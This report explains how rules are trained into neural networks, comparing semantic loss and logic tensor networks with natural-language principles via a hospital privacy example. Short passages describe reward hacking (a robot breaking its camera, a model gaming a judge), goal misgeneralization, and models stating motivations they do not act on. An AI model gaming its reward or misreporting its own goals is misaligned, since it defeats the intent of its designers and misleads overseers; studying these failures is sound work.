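# Differentiable logic constraints and natural-language principles as ways to train rules into AI models

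## What it means to train a rule into a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large set of numbers, its parameters, rather than on instructions written by a programmer. Developers set the parameters by collecting examples, measuring how badly the network does on them, and letting an algorithm adjust the numbers until it does better. This suits tasks that are easier to show than to explain, such as telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, but is more awkward for rules. A hospital can state in one line that its software must keep patients' names inside the building. A network has no place to insert that line, so developers have to add the rule through training.

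Researchers have two main ways to train a rule into a neural network. They can write the rule as a formula in formal logic and convert it into a mathematical penalty that training can reduce. Or they can write the rule in ordinary language and have a language model (a network trained to produce text) apply it, evaluate outputs against it, or learn from it. A developer choosing between them would want to know which works more reliably on unfamiliar inputs, which is harder to game, and which lets people see the rule the network has actually learned.

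### How training works

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are poor and small when they are good. In the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) compares the loss to the height of a landscape and training to a ball rolling downhill in the dark. The gradient is the slope of this landscape, which shows how much the loss would rise if each parameter rose a little. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small step downhill, θ → θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where θ is a parameter, J the loss and ε the size of the step. A rule can therefore affect the network only if breaking it changes J in a way that produces a nonzero gradient. A true-or-false value has zero gradient almost everywhere, so much of the work on logical rules goes into getting a slope from a formula. Gradient descent also finds only a low point near where it started, and networks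 with equally low losses can behave quite differently on new inputs.

Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as instructions paired with good responses. Hanada describes one project that used about a million such pairs and another that got good results from only 1,000.

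In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable, without anyone supplying the right answer. The score, or reward, can come from people, a second network that predicts what people would prefer, a program such as a proof checker, or a judge, which is a language model that scores outputs against a written standard. Training lowers a loss and raises a reward, but otherwise the two do roughly the same job, as Rudner and Toner point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021). This report uses "training signal" for both.

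### One rule, written twice

Take the hospital's rule: "If a message contains a patient's name, do not send it outside the hospital." Writing it as a formula requires predicates, which are yes-or-no properties. Let Name(m) be true when message m contains a patient's name, and External(m) true when m goes to someone outside the hospital. The rule becomes

Name(m) → ¬External(m), for every message m,

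where the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". A formula is true or false of any given situation, and here there are only four situations to check. The formula is false when a message contains a name and goes outside. It is true in the other three cases, which include every message without a patient's name, wherever that message goes.

The same concern could be written as a principle, meaning a rule or value in ordinary language, such as "protect patients' privacy when you send messages". The principle and the formula disagree about some messages. A note about the retired judge in room 12 with the rare blood disease contains no name, so sending it outside the building satisfies the formula but clearly violates the principle. A referral letter to a specialist in another city needs the patient's name, so it violates the formula, though most people applying the principle would allow it.

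Neither version has any effect until a grounding connects its words to the world. In logic tensor networks, described in *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020), a grounding assigns numbers to each object and a function to each predicate. The function, often a neural network, takes in the object's numbers and returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The predicate Name would then be a network that takes in the text of a message and returns, for example, 0.9. (Logicians also use "grounding" for putting particular objects in place of the variables in a formula, which the paper calls "instantiation".) Principles need grounding too. The word "privacy" has to refer to the right facts about the right people, and a language model learns that link, well or badly, from its earlier training on text.

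### The written rule, the training signal and the learned rule

The hospital's written rule, the training signal computed from it, and the learned rule are three different things. The learned rule is whatever pattern the trained model's behaviour actually shows. It is easy to conflate the three by saying that the hospital's rule is in the network after training.

Suppose a formula is broken when a message containing a patient's name is sent outside the hospital. For one message, the network puts the probability that it contains a name at p = 0.9, and has a probability q = 0.8 of sending it outside. A crude penalty is the product p × q = 0.72, which is the chance that the message breaks the formula if the two are independent. Gradient descent can reduce this penalty by lowering q, which keeps the message inside as the hospital wants, or by lowering p, which makes the network stop recognising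 the name. The slopes are nearly the same, 0.9 with respect to q and 0.8 with respect to p. Either change works because the penalty is calculated from the network's estimates about the message rather than from what the message contains and where it goes. Semantic loss, a more careful penalty that starts from the probability that a formula holds, shares this feature.

With the principle, the training signal is a judge's score for each message the model drafts. If the judge tends to give high marks to drafts that open with a solemn paragraph about confidentiality, the model will learn to write those openings, whether or not the patient's name appears further down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a reward from an AI judge compresses another model's approximation of human values and carries over that model's blind spots.

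The learned rule can differ from the written one even when the training signal is faultless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which during training nearly always meant collecting the coin. The hospital could have the same problem. If every message with a patient's name in the training data happened to be a discharge letter, a network that had learned "keep discharge letters inside" would make no mistakes on that data. Calling this a learned rule does not imply that the network has an intention. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's goal purely by whether its behaviour is consistent with performing some task well, and does not require the model to represent the goal internally.

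Rudner and Toner draw a similar distinction between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system does once deployed). They start from what the designer wants, but starting from a written text is more useful here because formulas and principles are both texts, and the interesting difference is what happens to them afterwards. The designer's intent still matters, because a text can fail to capture it. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, warn that a model may provably satisfy a formal specification and still not do what the user intended. This can happen through a reasoning shortcut, in which the network satisfies the formula by giving its predicates unintended meanings.

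Companies that train models on principles run into the same gaps. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and gives four reasons why the models depart from it. Training may lag behind revisions of the text, may accidentally teach something contrary to it, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, as in the coin example.

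A rule that works only through training is a soft constraint. Training penalizes the model for breaking the rule, but the model may still break it. If the hospital instead put a filter on its mail server to block any outgoing message in which it detects a patient's name, that would be a hard constraint, because it prevents the output whatever the model has learned. Marra and colleagues rightly insist on the difference between encouraging compliance and enforcing it, though they add that the guarantees of such a filter depend on assumptions about perception. The hospital's filter, for example, would not block a message if it failed to detect the name in it.

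### Three tests for a trained rule

**Behaviour out of distribution.** An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. A trained rule passes this test to the extent that the model's behaviour still matches the written rule on such inputs. The hospital might try messages in a language missing from the training set, or a new kind of recipient, such as an outside billing contractor.

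Evidence of which rule a model has learned has to come from cases where the written rule and its likely rivals lead to different decisions. For example, a lunch invitation that mentions a patient can separate "keep names inside" from "keep discharge letters inside", but a discharge letter can't, because both rules would keep it inside. How a model fails also matters. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while an expert guide showed the way. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the guide with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully through the obstacles, even though it could observe the penalties it kept collecting. Both failures are out of distribution, but the second is more worrying because the agent was competently following a different rule.

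One test set is not enough to show that a model generalises. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 128 examples of a task in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, then evaluated them on seven unfamiliar test sets. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 86.0% on one set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. Success on one set also did not reliably predict success on another. Once the researchers removed the part of each score that ordinary accuracy explained, scores on the same two sets could rise and fall together for one model and move in opposite directions for another. The study covered only one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold everywhere, but it is reason enough to distrust a claim based on a single test set.

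*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a more demanding version of the test, which holds back whole requirements as well as examples. For instance, the hospital could train the model to protect names and record numbers, then check whether it also protects photographs. The paper's simplest guarantee needs about 3,500 new requirements to estimate, within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how much worse a model does across the whole population of requirements than on the ones it trained on. Performance here is measured by average squared violation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer requirements might be enough in practice, but nobody is likely to write even 350 for one hospital.

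Language models pose a further difficulty because hardly anyone knows what their pretraining text left out. To get inputs that were certainly unfamiliar, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on clean children's stories and then introduced typos. For a commercial model, "out of distribution" can usually mean only "unlike the data used to train this rule". A logic-trained image classifier and a large language model may therefore both pass an "out-of-distribution" test without facing comparably unfamiliar inputs.

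**Resistance to reward hacking.** Reward hacking is scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted the signal to measure. Hanada repeats the standard example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it detects no rubbish, so it can earn the reward by breaking its own camera. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call it "specification gaming" when behaviour satisfies the literal objective but misses the intended outcome. The coin agent is not an example of reward hacking, because its reward was correct. Some authors group the two problems together, but they have different remedies, since the robot needs a better signal and the coin agent needs more varied training.

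A signal resists hacking to the extent that raising the score does not lower real performance. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They prove that, over all stochastic policies (all ways of choosing actions with some randomness), this is possible only if one of the two rewards is constant. A constant reward gives a model nothing to learn from, so no useful imperfect signal is unhackable when the model's behavior is unrestricted. Formulas and judges can therefore be compared only by how well they resist hacking.

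Detecting reward hacking requires comparing the training signal over time with an independent check, such as a clerk who reads a sample of outgoing mail for patients' names. Hacking shows up where the signal keeps improving while the check gets worse. Wang and colleagues explain that the two often agree at first because a high score does go with quality early in training, and only strong optimisation pushes the model towards outputs that the evaluator has rarely seen. Good results after light training are therefore weak evidence that the signal is sound. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists what a defensible report of reward hacking should state, including whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, and whether the behaviour persists when the loophole is closed. Persistence is important for trained rules because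 it suggests that the exploit has become part of the learned rule.

**Inspectability of the learned rule.** A learned rule is inspectable to the extent that people can find out what it is and use it to predict what the model will do in untested cases. Both methods let people read the written rule, but that doesn't make the learned rule inspectable, because the two may differ.

Asking a model whether it follows a rule gives weak evidence that it does. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports experiments that used midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning for behaviour, to give models a set of motivations. In some settings, the motivations did not carry over to behaviour as expected, but the model still stated them when asked.

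Logic constraints do not automatically make a trained model easier to inspect than natural-language principles do. Marra and colleagues point out that when a formula serves only as a penalty during training, as with semantic loss, the trained model contains no symbolic reasoning to inspect. If a system keeps its predicates and formula explicit while it runs, a person can trace a decision back to "Name was true", but this does not explain why the network assigned that value. Evidence for either method would be stronger if an investigator could examine the model, state the rule it follows, and correctly predict how it handles new messages. An investigator could also change the network's internal value for Name from true to false. If this releases the message, that value probably does play the part its label suggests.

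### Where the two methods come from

The work on formulas belongs to neurosymbolic AI, the attempt to combine neural networks with explicit logic. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) describes early systems such as KBANN, which built if-then rules into the connections of a network, and penalty logic, which gave each formula a weight and constructed a network whose energy was lowest when it satisfied the formulas best. The current methods date from around 2016, when *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016) described a network that computes the truth value of a logical clause from the truth values of its parts. Semantic loss followed in 2018. Training on principles is newer and grew out of reinforcement learning from human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces many of those ratings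 by having a language model apply a list of written principles. The lists have since grown into long public documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers the company's general-access models. The two lines of work have mostly used different models, tasks and measures of success, and few experiments train the same model on the same rule in both ways.

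## Semantic loss: training on the probability that a formula holds

The crude penalty p × q in the hospital example is the probability that a message breaks the rule. Semantic loss starts from the probability that the rule holds, and it works for any formula built from a fixed set of yes-or-no predicates. The definition comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. Let a network have outputs p₁, …, pₙ, where pᵢ is the probability that predicate Xᵢ is true. An assignment x settles every predicate as true or false. The semantic loss of a formula α is

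L(α, p) = −log Σ ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ), summed over every assignment x that satisfies α,

where P(xᵢ) is pᵢ if x makes Xᵢ true and 1 − pᵢ if x makes it false. To compute it by hand, list the assignments that satisfy the formula, multiply out the probability of each, add these up and take minus the logarithm.

Suppose the hospital's network reads a new message, gives a probability of 0.8 that it contains a patient's name, and has a probability of 0.6 of sending it outside the hospital. The formula Name → ¬External has two variables, so there are four truth assignments to check.

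| Contains a name | Goes outside | Probability | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | false |
| yes | no | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | true |
| no | yes | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | true |
| no | no | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | true |

The last three rows add up to 0.52, so the loss is −ln 0.52, or about 0.654. As with the crude penalty, training can reduce this loss by lowering either of the two probabilities.

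Developers rarely train on this number alone. They multiply it by a weight w, which sets how much the rule counts relative to everything else, and add it to the loss they already use. The calculation uses only the formula and the network's outputs, so it works on unlabelled messages.

### Why the loss takes this form

Many other penalties would also fall as the rule became more likely to hold. Xu and colleagues argue for semantic loss by listing properties that a loss for formulas ought to have and proving that it is the only function with all of them, up to a constant multiplier.

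The most important property is monotonicity. If one formula entails another, meaning that the second is true whenever the first is, the first must have at least as large a loss. For example, a hospital's ban on all outside messages would entail the rule about names, since any message that obeys the ban also obeys the names rule. With the numbers above, the ban holds with probability 0.4, so its loss is 0.916, compared with 0.654 for the names rule.

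Monotonicity also implies that logically equivalent formulas have the same semantic loss, because each entails the other and so neither can have a smaller loss. For example, "if a message contains a name, it stays inside" and "if a message goes outside, it contains no name" both have a loss of 0.654. Penalties built on fuzzy truth values, which allow degrees between true and false, can differ for these two formulas.

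Under the identity axiom, the loss is zero when every output is exactly 0 or 1 and the formula specifies exactly that assignment. Combined with monotonicity, this means that every definite answer satisfying the formula has zero loss, so semantic loss does not rank the answers a rule permits. For example, the loss is zero whether the network assigns probability 1 to the message having no name and to sending it outside, or probability 1 to the message having a name and to keeping it in.

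Another axiom requires semantic loss to agree with cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a classifier on labelled examples. When the formula is a single predicate, such as Name, the semantic loss must be proportional to −log p. If a clerk has marked the message as containing a name, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223 whether we treat the mark as a label or as a formula with one predicate. Ordinary labels are thus a special case of formulas, which matters a good deal for language models.

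Most of the remaining axioms are routine. For example, a formula that is always true has no loss, and the losses of two rules about unrelated predicates add up. The exception is an axiom Xu and colleagues call exponential additivity. For formulas that cannot both be true, it requires exp(−loss) to add up as probabilities do. This comes close to assuming that the loss is minus the log of a probability, and someone who rejected the axiom could reasonably choose another loss. The theorem gives semantic loss a clear meaning, but experiments are needed to show whether a network learns more from it.

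### The cost of adding up assignments

The number of assignments to check grows from four with two predicates to more than a billion with thirty. Computer scientists call the sum inside the logarithm a weighted model count. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) notes that computing it for arbitrary formulas is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows an efficient general method for that.

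Many useful formulas are much easier to handle than the worst case because their assignments share parts. Xu and colleagues exploit this by compiling the formula into a circuit of AND and OR gates before training starts. They then replace each AND with a multiplication and each OR with an addition, feed in the network's probabilities at the bottom, and read off the formula's probability at the top.

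This works only if the alternatives under each OR exclude each other (determinism) and the inputs to each AND involve different predicates (decomposability). The hospital's rule is equivalent to "no name, or not outside", but adding those two probabilities gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is too high because it double-counts messages that satisfy both. Written as "no name, or a name and not outside", the rule gives the correct probability, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. A pass up the circuit computes the loss and a pass down computes its gradient, both in time proportional to the circuit's size. For the formula "exactly one of these n predicates is true", this cuts the work from around n² steps to around n. For some formulas, though, the circuit can grow exponentially, and finding the best order in which to branch on the predicates is also a hard problem.

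Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the outputs are independent once the network has read its input. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 alone don't determine how often a name and an outside address occur together. If the system mostly sends messages outside when it finds no name in them, the chance of a violation could be as low as 0.4. If it sends out only messages with names, the chance is 0.6. The true loss could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.92, and assuming independence gives 0.654. The assumption makes the sum tractable and is also relevant to reasoning shortcuts.

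### The first experiments

Xu and colleagues started with a simple rule. A network that classifies images of handwritten digits has ten outputs, and exactly one of the ten digits is the right answer. The rule applies even to images without labels, though it doesn't help the network tell a 3 from an 8. With three classes instead of ten, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 satisfy "exactly one" with probability 0.47, for a loss of 0.755. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 reduce the loss to 0.196, whichever class gets the 0.9. On unlabelled images, the loss pushes the network towards a confident answer, and the network has to learn which answer is right from the few labelled images.

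For the main test, Xu and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and kept the labels on only 100 of the training images. Over ten runs, a network trained only on the labelled images averaged 78.46% accuracy on the standard test set, and the same network with semantic loss averaged 98.38%. An entropy regulariser, an older penalty on spread-out probabilities that uses no logical formula, reached 96.27%, so rewarding confidence alone gave about nine tenths of the improvement. Xu and colleagues note in favour of semantic loss that the entropy penalty has no obvious extension to more complicated rules. With labels on all the training images, semantic loss made almost no difference (99.36% against 99.34%), since a network that fits its labels already satisfies the rule.

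Results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. With 100 labels, semantic loss raised accuracy from 69.45% to 86.74%, compared with 81.46% for ladder networks, then a leading method for learning from few labels. With all the labels, accuracy fell slightly, from 89.87% to 89.81%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, semantic loss raised accuracy from 77.13% to 81.79% with 4,000 labels, in a single run.

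The other two tasks used more substantive rules, and every training example was labeled. In the first, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing, and the formula required the edges it chose to form a valid path. In the second, the network received a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to predict that person's ranking of four others. Each of its 16 outputs represented one item being in one position, so there were 65,536 possible output patterns, of which only 24 are rankings.

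| Test result (%) | Without semantic loss | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Paths: valid path | 6.99 | 69.89 |
| Paths: whole answer correct | 5.62 | 28.51 |
| Paths: single outputs correct | 85.91 | 83.14 |
| Sushi: valid ranking | 2.72 | 55.28 |
| Sushi: whole answer correct | 1.01 | 13.59 |
| Sushi: single outputs correct | 75.78 | 72.43 |

These effects are large, and the small drop in accuracy on single outputs seems worth accepting for answers whose parts are consistent. But the networks mostly got better at giving answers in a valid form. Only about a quarter of the valid sushi rankings were correct, though a random guess among the 24 possible rankings would be correct about 4% of the time.

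In all five experiments, the test examples came from the same source as the training examples, whether that was an image collection, a grid generator or a survey of 5,000 sushi eaters. The results show that a formula can improve accuracy on data like the training data, especially when labels are scarce or answers have a complicated structure. The experiments did not test the path-finding network on larger grids or the sushi network on people in another country.

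Eight years later, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, training networks with and without semantic loss on 18 tasks, including sushi ranking, Sudoku and road scenes. They scored consistency (the share of test predictions that satisfy the formula) separately from F1, a measure of correctness between 0 and 1. With formulas written by experts, semantic loss raised consistency on the sushi task from 0.06 to 0.88, but F1 only from 0.16 to 0.18. Averaged over all 18 tasks, F1 rose by less than 0.01. It rose most on Sudoku, from 0.74 to 0.85, but only 23% of the Sudoku predictions satisfied the rules of the game.

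That last figure is to be expected from a soft constraint. Bortolotti and colleagues also tested a hard constraint, a final layer that gives zero probability to any answer that breaks the formula, so its predictions were always consistent. But it was not always more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in a hundred classes, the hard layer had an F1 of 0.35, compared with 0.53 for semantic loss. Both methods depend on having the right formula. In one task, a language model wrote a formula that ruled out 98% of the valid answers, and training on it lowered consistency with the correct formula by 0.23.

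### From fixed outputs to generated text

A classifier produces all its output probabilities at once, but a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. The model gives a probability that the fifth token is "Osei" only once the first four are fixed. Ahmed and colleagues point out that computing the overall probability of even one such predicate is #P-hard, because it means summing over every possible sequence of earlier tokens. Compiling the formula into a circuit is therefore no longer enough, because the model's distribution is now a source of difficulty as well as the formula.

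Their answer, pseudo-semantic loss, gives up on the whole distribution and looks only at the neighbourhood of one sampled text:

1. Sample a text from the model.
2. At each position in turn, swap in every alternative token while leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and have the model compute the probability of each altered text.
3. At each position, rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. This gives the probability of each token given all the others, both before and after it.
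4. Treat the positions as independent, feed the rescaled probabilities into the formula's circuit, and take minus the log of the result.

In a simplified case, the hospital's model writes messages with just two tokens, a recipient ("ward" or "clinic") and a subject ("Osei" or "bed 12"). It writes "ward, Osei" with probability 0.5, "clinic, bed 12" with 0.3, and each of the other two messages with 0.1. Only "clinic, Osei" breaks the rule, so the true probability of a violation is 0.1. If the sample is "ward, Osei", swapping the recipient compares 0.5 with 0.1, so "clinic" has probability 1/6 given "Osei". Swapping the subject shows that "Osei" has probability 5/6 given "ward". The local estimate of a violation is therefore 1/6 × 5/6, or about 0.14. Averaged over all the samples the model might produce, the estimate is 0.19. Treating recipient and subject as independent would give 0.24. The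 local method is more accurate than that, but its average is still nearly double the true figure, and Ahmed and colleagues say it is unclear what guarantees can be proved for it in general.

The first tests of the method were puzzles. A network that filled in Sudoku grids one cell at a time solved 22.4% of test puzzles without the new loss and 28.2% with it. When the task was to find the easiest routes across maps from the computer game Warcraft, the new loss raised the share of correct routes from 62% to 66%.

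The test on an actual language model used the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to make it less toxic, and under their formula no text could contain any word from a downloaded list of profanities and slurs. The list broke down into 871 possibly bad tokens, some of them harmless except in combination with others. They had GPT-2 write 100,000 texts without prompts and scored them with Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier. They fine-tuned the model as usual on the less toxic half. They applied the pseudo-semantic loss to the toxic texts, reasoning that the near neighbours of a toxic text are mostly toxic too and should be made less probable. Trying every token at every position would have needed too much computing power, so they considered only the 10 most likely good tokens and the 470 most likely bad ones.

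They then gave the model prompts from a public collection of nearly 100,000 and sampled 25 continuations of each. The original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 34.1% of prompts. Fine-tuning on mild text alone, an earlier method, reduced this to 14.1%, and adding the pseudo-semantic loss reduced it to 9.8%. For toxic prompts, the figures were 67.3%, 35.7% and 20.1%. Both methods made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

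A hard constraint that blocked the listed words while the original GPT-2 was writing left the rate at 27.9%, so most of the toxicity that Perspective API detected did not depend on those words. Training against the same list, in addition to training on the mild text, reduced toxicity well beyond the listed words. This is welcome but slightly odd for a method meant to teach a precise rule. The reported results cover toxicity, which the formula only approximates, but not how often the trained model broke the formula itself.

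In *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) drop the word list, arguing that the pseudo-semantic approach cannot handle complex or implicit constraints. A word list would miss an insult made entirely of polite words, for example. The researchers replace the formula with a black-box classifier. A second, smaller network learns to estimate, after each token, the probability that the finished text will pass the classifier. Training then shifts the language model towards next tokens that make passing more likely. The method still uses the probability of satisfying a constraint, but estimates it with a network instead of calculating it with a circuit.

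On Llama-7B, a model more than fifty times the size of that GPT-2, this cut the share of toxic continuations in one test from 23.0% to 10.9%, compared with 12.3% for reinforcement learning with the same classifier. That classifier also scored the test, which is a weakness. Meng and colleagues warn that a poor classifier may rely on superficial shortcuts, which the model would then learn. Without a formula, there is also no guarantee that anyone can read exactly what the training penalises.

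### Training a language model to agree with itself

Semantic loss in its original form can still work on a language model if the predicates are answers to yes-or-no questions. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) did this with Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. The researchers asked it "Is a daffodil a flower?" and "Is a daffodil mortal?", took the probability of "yes" to each as p₁ and p₂, and applied the loss for "if it is a flower, it is mortal". As with the hospital's rule, three of the four pairs of answers satisfy the formula. In two of those three, the answer to the first question is "no", so the researchers added the first fact to the formula where they knew it to be true.

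With this addition, the only pair of answers that satisfies "it is a flower, and if it is a flower then it is mortal" is yes and yes, so the loss becomes −log p₁ − log p₂. This is ordinary cross-entropy on two labels, one known and one deduced. For facts of this kind, logic supplies labels before training that nobody had to write down.

The training data contained 1,072 facts and about 14,000 implications about 7 entities. The test used 12,636 facts about 85 entities not used in fine-tuning. When training included only facts from the "if" side of the rules, the model had an F1 of 0.98 on the conclusions for the new entities, and it accepted the conclusion in 99% of the cases where it accepted the premise. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.90 and 83% on these two measures. A system that corrects the model's answers with an external reasoning program reached 91% consistency.

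Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts scored an F1 of 0.01 on the conclusions, but this comparison overstates the benefit of semantic loss, because about 90% of the training facts were false statements and the ordinary model had learned to say "false". A fairer test lets both methods see a sample of premises and conclusions. With 5% of the facts, consistency was 92% with semantic loss and 82% without. With 10% it was 93% against 90%, and with 75% both reached 98%, while ordinary fine-tuning was slightly more accurate overall. The formula reduced the need for labeled data, but its advantage disappeared once there were enough labels, much as it had on MNIST.

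The new entities are better evidence of generalisation than anything in the 2018 experiments, but they were new only relative to the fine-tuning data. Macaw's pretraining data presumably covered many of these plants and animals, and the general rules were the same in training and testing. Calanzone and colleagues attribute the transfer to similarity between the entities. The experiment does not show how the model would handle a new kind of rule, or an entity absent from its pretraining data.

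### What 2026 added

Some methods called semantic loss involve little logic. In *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, Deshmukh and Gupta (2026) fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma to say whether one thing causes another, given a list of direct causes. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered "yes" to everything and was right 27.7% of the time. Adding a "semantic loss" raised accuracy to 70.4%, and they conclude that such a loss is essential for stable causal reasoning.

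Their figures do not support that. The added term is −log of the probability of "yes" if the list contains a chain of causes from one thing to the other, and of "no" otherwise. If the labels are correct, this term equals the cross-entropy they were already using, so adding it only gives that loss a little more weight. The model had scored 70.1% before any fine-tuning. Always answering "yes" was right 27.7% of the time, so always answering "no" would have been right about 72% of the time, more often than the trained model.

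Richardson, Anderson and colleagues made a more useful contribution in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (September 2026). They show that ordinary language-model pretraining is a case of semantic loss. The formula has one predicate for each token in a text, "this token is a valid continuation here", and joins these predicates with "and". If the model's next-token probabilities serve as the probabilities of the predicates, the formula's semantic loss equals the usual next-token loss.

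Richardson and colleagues measure how demanding a formula is by how hard it is to satisfy when a coin toss decides whether each predicate is true. Three of the four assignments satisfy the hospital's rule, so it carries −log₂(3/4), or about 0.4 bits. The formula for a 20-token sentence has a single satisfying assignment and carries 20 bits, the most possible. They suggest that this may partly explain why next-token training works so well, because demanding formulas can produce stronger gradients. The argument is suggestive at best, because they split the gradient into several factors, and the one that grows with the formula's demands is exactly cancelled by another. The result is the usual derivative of a logarithm, whose size depends on how improbable the formula currently is under the model. They acknowledge that a more demanding formula need not give larger or better updates.

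The paper also shows a practical problem with using token probabilities in formulas. After "A computer is not an", the word "airplane" is acceptable, but a small language model gave it a probability of only 0.0055 because dozens of other words were acceptable too. A semantic loss that used this number would treat a true statement as almost certainly false. Richardson and colleagues correct for the number of plausible alternatives, which raises the figure to 0.58. Calanzone and colleagues had largely avoided the problem by asking yes-or-no questions.

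With this correction, they tested twelve pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters for consistency. One test required a model to accept a given word in either a statement or its negation, but not in both. The models beat chance on only 16% to 23% of the examples. On simple implications, such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal", the larger models did worse. Gemma models beat chance on 80% of the examples at 270 million parameters, but on 45% at 12 billion. The probability of the implication is 1 − p₁(1 − p₂), so a model can score highly just by giving the premise a low probability p₁, and the lower scores need not mean that the larger models reason less well.

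Richardson and colleagues did not train any models on these constraints. They doubt that replacing next-token prediction with weaker logical rules would strengthen the training signal, because ordinary text already supplies the most demanding formulas. They think richer formulas may be most useful for deciding which examples a model should learn from.

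## Logic tensor networks and other penalties for breaking a formula

A logical loss is a training penalty computed from how far a network's outputs are from satisfying a formula. One kind, semantic loss, requires a sum that is too large to compute for some formulas. Logic tensor networks (LTNs) avoid the sum by calculating the whole formula's degree of truth from the degrees of truth of its parts, much as a calculator works through an expression with brackets. This takes little compute and works for almost any formula, but the result is no longer the probability that the rule holds.

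### Real Logic

Badreddine and colleagues call the language of LTNs Real Logic. As in the earlier grounding example, a constant, which names one object, stands for a vector (a list of numbers), and a predicate such as Name is usually a small network. Badreddine and colleagues interpret the predicate's truth value as the system's confidence. A variable stands for a finite batch of vectors, so "for every message" covers only the messages in the current training step.

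The connectives are arithmetic. If two parts of a formula have truth values a and b, the version that Badreddine and colleagues prefer computes

- "not a" as 1 − a
- "a and b" as ab
- "a or b" as a + b − ab
- "if a then b" as 1 − a + ab.

When every value is exactly 0 or 1, these agree with ordinary logic.

"For every" is a kind of average, called pMeanError:

1 − [ (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ ]^(1/p),

where n is the number of objects, aᵢ is the truth of the formula for object i, and p is a number of at least 1 that sets how strict the average is. Suppose three messages score 0.52, 0.9 and 1.0 on the hospital's rule. They fall short of full truth by 0.48, 0.1 and 0. With p = 1, the average shortfall is 0.193, so the rule has a truth of about 0.81. With p = 2, the squared shortfalls average 0.080, the square root is 0.283, and the truth is about 0.72. With p = 10 it is 0.57, and as p grows it approaches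 the score of the worst message, 0.52.

The choice of p also determines how much each message influences training. With p = 1, all three messages have the same slope. With p = 2, the slope for the worst message is 4.8 times the slope for the middle one, which helps if that message is a real violation and hurts if a clerk mislabelled it. Badreddine and colleagues acknowledge that with a low p, "for every" means something closer to "for some". Multiplying the truth values, as for "and", does not work for large batches, because a thousand messages that each score 0.99 would give a product of about 0.00004.

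An LTN combines the truth values of all its formulas in another average of this kind, and the loss is 1 minus the result. Labels are also written as formulas. If clerks have marked some messages as containing names, the formulas include "every message in this group satisfies Name" and "every message in the other group satisfies not-Name". Training therefore trades off fitting the labels against satisfying the rules.

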